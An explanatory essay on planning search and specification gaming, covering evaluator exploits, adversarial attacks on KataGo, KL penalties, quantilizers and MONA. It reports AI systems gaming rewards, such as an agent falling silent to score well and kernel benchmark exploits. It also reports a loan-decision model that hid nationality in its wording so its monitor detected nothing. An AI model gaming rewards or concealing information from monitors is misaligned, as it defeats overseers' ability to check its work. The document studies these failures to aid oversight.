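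Every realistic evaluator overrates some plans. The space of possible plans is so large that some overrated plans will probably get higher ratings than any good plan. An agent that aims for a high rating has no reason to prefer a good plan to one that exploits the evaluator's mistakes. As its search improves, it gets better at finding both, so designers who improve the search also need an evaluator that is harder to exploit.

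Turner prefers an agent that cares about the outcome itself. If the delivery robot wanted the recipient to have the parcel, a plan that only fooled its own judgement would not achieve that. The robot would then have a reason to avoid searching for such plans, just as a person who wants to stay healthy has a reason to avoid looking for a doctor who misreads test results.

One reply to this argument is that real agents do not search all possible plans. The argument is strongest for a planner that finds the highest-rated plan of all, while best-of-4 chooses from only four samples from a policy. The best-of-n results show that selecting with a flawed score can do more good than harm up to a point. This supports limiting the search, but the limit has to be measured again whenever the policy, the evaluator or the task changes.

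Designers can also make the evaluator give lower ratings when it is uncertain, and Yu and colleagues' results show that this can work well in practice. But the search then optimises against this penalty too. The round-trip check in the previous section lost some of its benefit when the search ran longer, and the penalty could weaken in the same way. Training an agent on an overseer's approval, which a later section covers, also depends on how well the overseer can judge.

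The most serious objection is that the alternative, an agent that cares about deliveries, still has to predict which plan will deliver the parcel, and its estimates contain errors. If it picks the plan with the highest estimate, it is subject to the optimizer's curse like any other planner. Turner answers that such an agent can choose how to search and would avoid kinds of search that tend to mislead it. That requires the agent to recognise when its judgement is unreliable, and designers would need a way to train this kind of goal and check that training had produced it. Turner's argument gives a good reason not to trust a high rating that came from a strong search, but it does not yet provide a replacement for evaluators.

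### Keeping a second measure out of the search

An overseer can make specification gaming easier to detect by keeping some evidence where the search cannot optimise for it.

1. **Choose the second measure before the search starts.** Keep it out of the planner's score, the policy's training and any prompts. It should fail for different reasons than the stated goal does. For the robot it could be the recipient's confirmation, and for a kernel, input sizes that the search has not used. It can be slow or expensive, since only selected plans need it. For one of AlphaEvolve's constructions, Georgiev and colleagues used two other AI systems to produce a proof and check it formally, which covered every case and not just those the evaluator had scored.

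2. **Add any hard limits that are available.** The Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates that an H100 graphics processor needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in a common number format. If a kernel appears to be faster, something is wrong with the measurement or the kernel, and nobody has to understand the exploit to know this.

3. **Compare the measures as the search budget grows.** Run the same situations with, for example, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates. For each selected plan, record the predicted score, the score after execution and the second measure. If the predicted score rises but the executed score does not, suspect the world model. If the executed score rises while the second measure falls, suspect the goal. Small samples can hide this. A drop from 79.3% to 71.5%, as on GSM8K, is twice its standard error only with about 250 independent problems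 at each budget.

4. **Set the budget by the second measure.** Stop at or before its peak. If it falls from the first extra candidate, don't select by this score at all.

5. **Inspect the highest-scoring outputs first.** In the invented best-of-n example, 1,000 candidates would contain about 50 exploits, all of them at the top of the ranking. A reviewer who reads the top 20 sees only exploits, while a random sample of 20 contains about one. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) applies this order to Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the procedure reviews the fastest correct kernel, rejects it if it games the task or merely calls existing PyTorch functions, and moves on to the next fastest.

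6. **Repair the goal and test again with fresh cases.** The KernelBench developers found that new exploits appear after they patch the known ones, and that these are often harder to detect. Zhong and colleagues automate part of this work with a loop that alternates between attacking a verifier and fixing it. Once a team has used the second measure to choose between plans or repairs, it has become part of the search, and the team needs another measure, or at least new cases, for the next round.

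## Telling good surprises from blunders in Go and chess

A second measure can show how often a search goes wrong across hundreds of cases, but when an agent proposes one strange action with a high value estimate, someone still has to decide whether it is a discovery or a mistake. Go and chess players have faced this decision for years, and their conditions are good because their engines search with exact rules and have the right goal, winning. The remaining errors come from the learned policy and value estimate.

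### Move 37 and move 78

AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which professionals thought gave away too much territory. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of this move at one in 10,000. AlphaGo's policy had first learned from thousands of expert games, so the figure is best read as an estimate of how likely a strong human was to play the move. Commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

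In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, to which DeepMind gives the same odds. AlphaGo replied with a mistake and went on to lose. According to tweets by Demis Hassabis quoted in NPR (2016), AlphaGo's value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and the figure "dived" only at move 87.

An observer at move 37 knew that strong players almost never chose this move and that AlphaGo's search had ranked it above the familiar ones. Both facts were weak evidence of the move's quality, because human habits can be wrong and AlphaGo plays the move its search ranks highest even when that move is a blunder. The win is also weak evidence, since AlphaGo won four of the five games and might have won this one with an ordinary move.

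At move 79, an observer with access to the value network would have seen a comfortable lead. An alarm for improbable actions by AlphaGo would have fired at move 37, which was a good move, and might have missed the mistake at move 79. The improbability of Lee's move was a better warning. His move led to a position to which AlphaGo's policy had assigned a very low probability, and learned estimates tend to be least reliable in such positions. An overseer should therefore log how improbable the agent's situation is, as well as its actions.

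A forecast of 70% should fail three times in ten, so one defeat does not prove that the estimate was wrong. But there is a limit on how often a good estimate can collapse. If an estimate of winning is accurate on average at every stage and now stands at p, the chance that it will ever fall to x or lower is at most

(1 − p) / (1 − x)

A sound win estimate can fall from 70% to 10% in up to a third of games, but it should fall from 99% to 10% in at most about 1.1%. Overseers can count these falls in their own logs, though the count comes too late to help in the game where the fall occurs.

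NPR also reported that AlphaGo's programmers did not think they played Go well enough to test it for weaknesses. A few years later, another team trained a program to do that kind of testing.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Their attacker started as a random network and played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It used a form of Monte Carlo tree search that took the opponent's replies from KataGo's own policy, and it learned only from its own moves. This training rewarded it for beating KataGo, not for playing well in general. The team first moved the attacker on to stronger versions of KataGo, then let KataGo search more.

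The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used for KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained with, the attacker's scattered stones then cancelled much of KataGo's territory. When Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

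Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, surrounds the ring from outside, and captures it. The attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting they estimate is already much stronger than the best humans. At ten million simulations per move, the attacker still won 72% of games, but only 50 were played, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

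KataGo's value estimate gave little warning. For most of the game it typically put KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and it often fell only one move before the capture. If a 99% estimate were accurate on average, KataGo would have lost about ten of those 1,052 games. The attacker's network, which had learned from different games, gave less confident estimates for the same boards, and its estimates changed much more slowly.

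The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every human in normal play, yet human amateurs beat the attacker. No single ranking by strength can describe these three results, so a record of beating strong opponents is poor evidence of how well a program plays in positions those opponents never create. Professionals had used KataGo for analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before.

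People could also learn the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time, without help from a computer. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs. The human judged these positions better than KataGo did. Once someone points out the ring, even a novice can see that it needs saving, while KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays near 99%.

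### Why more search helped without removing the blind spot

The attacker's win rate fell as KataGo searched more, from 97.3% at 4,096 simulations (without the rule against early passing) to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. More search helps because simulations follow the exact rules of Go. When a simulation reaches the capture, the stones come off the board, leaving the value network a position it can evaluate accurately. Simulations that stop earlier return the network's mistaken estimate, and the search averages thousands of these.

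Reaching the capture takes a lot of computation. Suppose each position offers three moves worth considering. A search of 4,096 simulations can then cover every continuation to a depth of 7 moves, and a search of ten million can cover them to a depth of 14. About 2,400 times as much computation only doubles the depth. If the decisive moves have low priors, finding them takes even longer.

The mistaken estimate also makes the saving move harder to find. If KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, a move that saves it and a move on the far side of the board both appear to give a 99% chance of winning. The search then has almost no basis for ranking the saving move higher. An error shared by all candidate moves usually leaves their ranking intact, but this one hides the difference between saving the ring and losing it.

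KataGo's developer explained the blind spot in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a blog post about later attacks. Rings are rare when the program plays itself, so it has few examples to learn from. They also vary enormously in features such as their size, the state of the group inside, and how many free points surround each group. The network's knowledge of ordinary fights does not carry over well to these cases.

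The same comment describes a blind spot that search fixes more easily. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo receives this rule as an input, but the developer found that the network's predictions in these positions do not change when the rule does. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so a modest search can play it out and apply the rule correctly. An engine's search can therefore apply the rules exactly even when its evaluation fails to account for one of them.

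Comparing the estimate without search to the estimate after a large search is therefore a useful test of a surprising move, but a stable estimate is only weak evidence that the move is good. If the estimate stays at 99% from 1,000 simulations to 100,000, the move may be good, or its refutation may be too deep for either search to find.

### Defences that stopped only the known attacks

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. They trained new attackers against each defended program, because a program could stop the original attacker just by memorising its games.

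The KataGo defence started a small share of practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written ring positions. The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. The third used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which could explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. They estimated that the program reached the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations per move.

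| Program attacked | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, with the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings for longer | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
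| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Wang and colleagues measured the first three rates. The 27% comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, and Tseng and colleagues measured the rest. The attackers differ from program to program, so a lower rate may mean a weaker attacker rather than a better defence. For instance, the May 2024 network had trained on more attacks than the December network but faced a new attacker that built bigger rings, and it lost more often with the same amount of search.

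Every attack in the table uses some form of ring. The variations look minor to people and are equally easy for them to answer, but training the program against one variation did not protect it well against the next. The gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations. The vision transformer also failed, so the convolutional network can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots.

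After nine rounds of defensive training, KataGo nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against, provided it searched a little. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations but only 4% when it ran 4,096. Retraining KataGo to stop a known attack took little computation, but finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

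More recent evidence is anecdotal. In an August 2026 interview with Lantz, in *Go Lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse said that the most obvious ring attacks no longer work on KataGo because its developers trained it on them. He also thinks many other exploitable patterns exist, most of them harder for people to understand. His first claim is plausible, but Tseng and colleagues beat networks that had also trained on earlier ring attacks. Settling the question would require training a new attacker against the current network.

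### AlphaZero's sacrifices and four grandmasters

AlphaZero, which learned chess from self-play alone, surprised players in a different way. It would give up a pawn or a piece to free its other pieces or restrict the opponent's king. Spectators saw no return at first, and the benefit sometimes appeared only twenty or more moves later, further ahead than they could calculate.

AlphaZero's results made it hard to dismiss these sacrifices as blunders. In the 2017 match that Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, then the leading conventional engine, and drew the other 72. Critics objected to the playing conditions, including a fixed minute per move, but AlphaZero also won a later 1,000-game match by 155 wins to 6. These results support AlphaZero's judgement in general, but they do not show that any particular sacrifice was sound, and the games people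 study most are its wins.

Much of what AlphaZero learned is familiar to people. The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts* describes a study in which researchers tested its network on about 100,000 human games for ideas such as king safety and material advantage. They found that it learned the value of the pieces first and basic openings soon afterwards. It is harder to say whether people can learn the part that is new to them.

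Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract that part and teach it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compare a line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with a worse one from the same position. Find a direction v in the network's internal numbers z for which v · z is higher along the better line, using as few of the numbers as possible. Each such direction is a candidate concept.
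2. Train a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that show the concept. Keep the concept only if this student then chooses more of the stronger version's moves in new positions.
3. Keep the concepts that are characteristic of AlphaZero's games and not of human ones.
4. Pick positions that show each remaining concept clearly, and use them as puzzles with AlphaZero's moves as the solutions.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, lists the four grandmasters who took part as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first solved puzzles without feedback, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to further puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) report in the version published in the journal PNAS that all four improved after the learning phase. They call the study preliminary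 and the result a proof of concept.

Four people are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. If each grandmaster had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in sixteen. All of them studied AlphaZero's solutions, so the study had no comparison group to show how much they would have gained from practising on ordinary puzzles. The last set of puzzles may also have been easier than the first.

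Even with a larger sample, the puzzles would still reward grandmasters for learning to predict AlphaZero, because they counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer. An overseer also needs to reject the engine's move when it is wrong. A test of that skill would mix surprising but sound moves with blunders, all with high value estimates, and ask players to accept or reject each one. KataGo's lost games would supply plenty of blunders for a Go version.

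The experiment gives some grounds for hope, because at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar moves follow patterns that top players can learn from examples, without a verbal explanation. But Schut and colleagues selected concepts that another network could learn, and worked with some of the best players in the world, so we can infer little from their result about the concepts they discarded or about less expert reviewers.

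### Whether Go players learned to judge engine moves

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman Go program to compare the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the program's choice. Human decisions became significantly better after such programs arrived. Players also made more novel moves (ones nobody had played before in the same sequence), and novelty became associated with better decisions.

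Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) found a similar improvement in 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals. The improvement was greatest early in the game, where players can prepare at home with an engine. This could mean that players learned why the engine's moves work, or that they memorised more of them. Either would produce equally good moves until the opponent leaves the prepared sequence.

Both studies also used an engine to measure the quality of play. This is reasonable for ordinary positions, since the engines are much stronger than the players. But a professional would score well for copying an engine's mistake and badly for correctly rejecting it, so neither study can show whether people became better at noticing when engines are wrong.

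The results are less favorable for later parts of the game. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professional games from 1980 to 2026. They represented each position as a network of stone groups and contested areas, with links that show how strongly the fate of one depends on that of another. They measured tension as the largest eigenvalue of this network, which is high when one move can affect many parts of the board.

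Professionals now maintain more tension than they did before AlphaGo, closer to the engines' level. But in balanced positions, their error rate still rises steadily through the late middlegame, while the engines' rate seems to stay low. Players seem to have copied the engines' tendency to enter complicated positions without gaining the same ability to handle them. Tension began rising around 2008, though, so AlphaGo cannot be the whole cause.

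Many players rely on engine moves they cannot explain. Fanatical Futurist's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026), a repost of an article by Michelle Kim for MIT Technology Review, describes professionals who train to reproduce engine moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasons for them. In the article, Lee Sedol compares this to copying from "an answer key". In *AI is rewiring how the world’s best Go players think*, a post on a computer chess forum, towforce (2026) quotes Kim's finding that even top players, including the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, do not understand all of the engines' moves.

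Shin's moves match the engine's first choice a little over 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. This number is hard to interpret because a position often has several almost equally good moves, so a player can differ from the engine most of the time and lose very little.

In the interview with Lantz, Morse says that weaker players often look up KataGo's preferred move and become far too sure that it is right. Morse instead predicts the result first, for instance that a different order of moves would gain half a point, and then checks it. If KataGo's estimate drops by three points, Morse can look for the specific error in the reasoning. Someone who sees the answer first never finds out what they would have expected. Strong players sometimes disagree with the engine even after study. Shin has pointed out moves in his own championship games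 where he believes KataGo's recommendation is a mistake.

Shin's match against KataGo in July 2026 shows how a surprise can mislead even someone who practises with the engine. Shin started each of the three games with two stones on the board, which Morse values at about 18 points. On the third move of the first game, KataGo approached a corner from an unusual distance. Morse considers the move extremely unlikely under the settings in use. Shin took it as a sign that KataGo would play tricky moves to exploit him rather than its best moves. He defended too much, then attacked too hard to make up for it, and lost.

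He won the other two games, and neither win depended on explaining strange moves. In the second, he steered one corner into a long, complicated sequence that he had memorised from his work with KataGo. In the third, he repeatedly accepted small losses to simplify the position, and finished 11.5 points ahead. A player with a large enough lead can give up part of it to avoid positions that the engine evaluates better than he does.

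### What makes a surprise easier to judge in a game

A Go player who doubts an engine's move can test it in ways that are rarely available elsewhere. Because the rules are exact, anyone can set up the position again and play it out. The game usually ends within 300 moves, with a result both sides accept. Replaying it takes only computing time, so nobody has to judge the move from a single game.

Suppose a surprising move seems to raise the chance of winning from 50%, with the familiar move, to 60%. Playing about 390 games from the position after each move would usually be enough to confirm a difference of that size. Confirming a five-point difference would take about 1,560 games from each position. An engine can play these games against itself, but then both sides share the same blind spots. If neither side's network recognises that a ring of stones in Go is in danger, the attacking side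 may never try to capture it, and the ring will wrongly appear safe even after hundreds of games.

The replays should therefore include other opponents, such as an engine with a different design, an expert who thinks the move is wrong, and above all a program trained to refute it. Wang and colleagues exposed KataGo's weakness by rewarding an opponent for finding it. Adding engines with different designs is not enough, since ring attacks also worked on several other engines that had learned from self-play.

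Even a clear result depends on the scoring rules. The early-passing attack won under the computer rules that KataGo had trained with, but human players would normally have agreed that the attacker's scattered stones were dead and removed them. Someone had to look at the final board to see that the win depended on this difference in scoring.

Each of these advantages is weaker outside games. Replaying the delivery robot's plan inside its world model may repeat the original error, and the corridor may be arranged differently by the time of a second real trial. Even if the parcel arrives on time, the team does not know whether the robot woke the patient on its way past the bed.

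## Restricting what the search may choose

If people often cannot tell whether a surprising plan is good, designers can stop the planner from choosing most surprising plans. They can keep the planner close to human behaviour, cap how often it takes rare actions, train the agent to optimise only one step at a time, or reject plans that lead to forbidden states. These restrictions also block some of the discoveries that make search useful, so designers need to weigh the bad plans each one prevents against the good plans it rules out.

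### A penalty for leaving human behaviour

Ordinary tree search already penalises leaving the prior, but the penalty weakens as the search runs. Designers can instead fix its strength and measure the distance from a policy that imitates people. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, built such a planner for Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game in which everyone moves at once. It looks for the policy that maximises

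expected value − λ · KL(search policy, human policy)

For a single decision with known values, the solution gives each action a probability proportional to

P · exp(value / λ)

where P is the action's probability under the human-imitating policy. In the earlier two-move example, the rare move had a prior of 0.0001 and a value 0.10 above the familiar move's. Here it gets a probability of 0.03% at λ = 0.1, 1.5% at λ = 0.02 and 69% at λ = 0.01. Running the search for longer changes these figures only if it changes the value estimates.

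The direction of the divergence affects how much of the search policy the rare move gets. Ordinary tree search uses the opposite direction from Jacob and colleagues, and it gave the rare move 65% after 800 simulations, when λ was 0.035. With their divergence and the same λ, the rare move gets 0.17%.

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues kept ordinary tree search but gave it a human-imitating policy, limited it to 50 simulations per move, and tuned a constant c. Their chess policy imitated online players rated 1900 to 1999 and predicted 53.2% of such players' moves without search. Adding search raised this to 54.3% at c = 2 but lowered it to 52.4% at c = 0.5, which gives the policy less weight. In Go, the policy predicted 57.8% of moves without search, 58.5% with search at c = 2, and 57.1% at c = 0.5. With some settings, search won more than 90% of games against the policy alone and still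 predicted human moves better. These settings are for 50 simulations per move. In a position with 30 legal moves, a team that moved to 5,000 simulations would need a c about six times as large to keep the same λ.

In Diplomacy, the planner with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves as well as the imitating policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it predicted human moves better than a search with no penalty and scored slightly higher. In games among a mixed pool of programs, it averaged 32.9% of the points, against 31.3% for one of the unpenalised searches and 7.9% for the imitating policy. A mild penalty therefore need not lower the score when success depends on anticipating other players who behave somewhat like people.

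Jacob and colleagues wanted agents that people could understand and cooperate with, but tested them in games with exact rules and the right goal, so their results provide little evidence about errors in a learned model. *GoldenStart* (2026) provides some evidence about errors in learned value estimates, from a policy that learned from recorded data with a penalty for departing from it. The value estimates exceeded the true returns by 10.0 with no penalty, 7.0 with a penalty weight of 1, 1.1 with a weight of 10, and 0.4 with a weight of 100, where the true return was 9.3. Staying near recorded behaviour kept the policy where its estimates were roughly right.

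A planner can still leave that region if its mistaken estimate is high enough. Jacob and colleagues prove that the divergence from the human policy settles at or below D/λ, where D is an upper limit on the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, this bound is 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). An agent that always chose an action that the human policy chooses one time in 22,000 would have a divergence of 10 nats. It would do so only if the action seemed far better than every other action, but a model error can make an action seem that good.

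### Why an imitation of people is a weak anchor

The penalty also measures divergence from a network that imitates people, not from the people. Suppose the delivery robot's drivers would never take it through the gap while a patient is asleep there, but the network that imitates them gives this a probability of 0.01%. A planner that does it 0.01% of the time has zero divergence from the network, even though its divergence from the drivers is infinite.

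*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference becomes serious in new situations. A good imitator cannot be sure what its demonstrators would do in a situation it has never seen, so it must give some probability to many things they would never do. It should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviours. An agent that optimises reward can pick whichever of these behaviours scores best, and policies that earn nearly the maximum reward often have short descriptions, such as "take control of the reward signal and keep it high".

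Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and its reward was a small sentiment classifier's score of how positive the student's replies were. The untrained Mixtral model served as the base policy, and they limited the agent's total divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

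With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent used most of its nats on the first few silences, because once a transcript contains several empty turns, the base model predicts more of them. With 10 nats, the agent used almost its whole budget on switching to silence and succeeded part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

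A limit per token would have hidden how little protection there was. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer but kept the total budget the same, the average divergence per token fell, but silence was no less common. An overseer should therefore add up the divergence over a whole task. A robot that diverges by 0.1 nats on each of 100 decisions diverges by 10 nats in total.

Their theorem covers an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours short ones. When a simple event happens for the first time, some policy that behaved like the imitator until then can earn almost the maximum reward afterwards, while its total divergence from the imitator stays small. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have not yet happened run out slowly. The experiment supports only part of the theory, because no real network is such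 an imitator and silence is a simple policy for reasons unrelated to its high reward. But it shows that a divergence limit of ten nats, which sounds strict, can allow behaviour that no teacher in the training data would plausibly have shown.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious anchor, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any model of the demonstrators that is still plausible given the data. If three plausible models of the robot's drivers give the door 95%, 99% and 100%, and the gap 5%, 1% and 0%, the anchor gives the door 95% and the gap 0%. The remaining 5% is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If one of the plausible models describes the drivers correctly, an agent that stays close to this anchor is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the drivers.

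This imitator asks for help on a smaller and smaller proportion of decisions, approaching zero over time, but someone has to be available to help in the meantime. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the anchor for a realistic agent. An ensemble of imitating networks is an obvious approximation, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble may leave out the one model whose predictions would have differed.

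### Quantilizers

Under a KL penalty, a search can still choose any action with a prior above zero if its estimated value is high enough. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer to prevent this. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the quantilizer takes a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to choose each one, and ranks the actions by expected utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the trusted probabilities.

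The safety guarantee follows in two steps. Let p(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The top fraction has a total probability of q under the trusted distribution, so choosing within it means dividing by q:

Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiply both sides by h(a) and add up over all actions:

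Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a) · h(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it, so it covers harm from both wrong predictions and wrong goals.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer takes a one-in-10,000 action at most 1% of the time, however good the action looks. DeepMind put the odds of Move 37 at one in 10,000, so the quantilizer would have chosen a more ordinary move at least 99% of the time. Lowering q to 0.0001 would remove this limit, but the quantilizer could then cause 10,000 times as much harm as the trusted players.

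The same cap does not limit actions that are only moderately unusual. The robot's drivers headed for the gap 5% of the time. If the planner rates the gap highest, the top 1% of the trusted distribution consists entirely of the gap, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it on every trip. At q = 0.5 it would take the gap on 10% of trips. The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted behaviour is. If the drivers hit something once in 1,000 trips, q = 0.01 allows a collision on up to one trip in ten.

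Best-of-100 has the same cap as a quantilizer, but the quantilizer's choice ranks higher on average, above 99.5% of the trusted distribution rather than 99.0%. MIRI notes that quantilization is optimal among strategies that meet the harm limit. This is because a limit covering every possible kind of harm must cap each action's probability separately, and the best policy under those caps gives each action as much probability as its cap allows, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities add up to 1.

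When q is not too small, a quantilizer is easy to build. A developer can draw 10,000 candidates from the trusted policy, score them, keep the best 100 and pick one of those at random. For much smaller q this takes too many samples, and a reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

Repeated use weakens the guarantee. A robot that replans ten times and uses q = 0.5 each time can make a particular sequence of ten actions 1,024 times as likely as its drivers would. If the harms of separate decisions add up and no decision affects the next situation, the total expected harm is still at most twice the drivers'. But if harm comes from a combination of actions, as when the robot moves a barrier and later drives through the space, only a limit on the whole plan helps. Designers can apply q once to complete plans, but they then need a trusted distribution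 over them.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on what the stated goal leaves out. Carey splits true performance into the stated reward and an unstated remainder. If the remainder is never positive and the demonstrators lose k on average through it, a quantilizer's true performance is at least

average stated reward − k/q

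The guarantee no longer holds if the remainder can also be positive without limit. Suppose half the drivers' trips do 100 units of unstated good and the other half do 100 units of unstated harm. The average loss is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might select the harmful half and lose 100 units.

Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, the agent had to make a one-legged robot hop forward but was rewarded for how far the robot leaned. Agents trained with reinforcement learning gamed the reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better each time. Compared with plain imitation of the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. Pinball was the only task in which the guarantee applied, so a method with a formal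 guarantee need not do better than simple imitation. The quantilizers were networks trained on the best demonstrations, however, so they only approximated the definition.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. It replaces each response's reward with its rank among the reference model's responses, then trains with a KL penalty of weight β. At β = 0.01, the ideal policy raises the probability of only about the top 5% of responses, and at β = 0.001 of only about the top 1%. Using ranks also limits the effect of an overrated response, which can rank no higher than first however large its reward. At β = 0.01, the ideal policy multiplies a response's probability by at most about 100, much like a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

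### MONA and one-step optimisation

KL penalties and quantilizers restrict unusual actions whether or not anyone could see why they would be useful. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, instead restricts the agent to strategies whose value an overseer can foresee. It is a method for training a policy, so it applies before deployment rather than inside a planner.

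In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for everything that follows from it. The agent learns to maximise

reward now + expected sum of later rewards

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's judgement:

reward now + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training repeats the following loop:

1. The agent takes one action.
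2. The overseer scores it on its immediate result and on how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what the agent achieves later.
3. The training algorithm makes the action more or less likely according to that score alone.
4. The agent takes its next action, and no reward from that action counts towards the earlier one.

The agent can still learn long plans, provided that each step looks worthwhile to the overseer. Suppose the delivery robot could push the desk's tag reader closer to the corridor and then register parcels without entering the room. Ordinary training would give the push credit for every later false delivery, whereas MONA rewards it only according to the overseer's approval. The overseer doesn't have to work out the scheme, because an action with no apparent purpose gets no approval.

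### The loan experiment

In one test, Farquhar and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a two-step task. The model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the rewritten version. A second copy of the model monitored the rewriting and penalised any mention of nationality.

The applications were artificial. The correct decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow (income minus expenses) 70% of the time and with nationality 100% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore be right little more than 70% of the time, while one that used it without the monitor detecting it could be right every time.

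Both training methods used the same rewards at each step. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality. Under MONA, the agent scored about as high as possible without using nationality. The monitor detected nothing in either case, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. To test whether the decisions depended on nationality, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.

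The ordinary agent had learned to hide nationality in its tone. Two loan applications were identical except that one described a Welsh woman and the other an English woman. Each applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent was supposed to accept the Welsh woman's loan, and the rewritten version of her application described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. The rewritten version of the English woman's application warned that the margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration.

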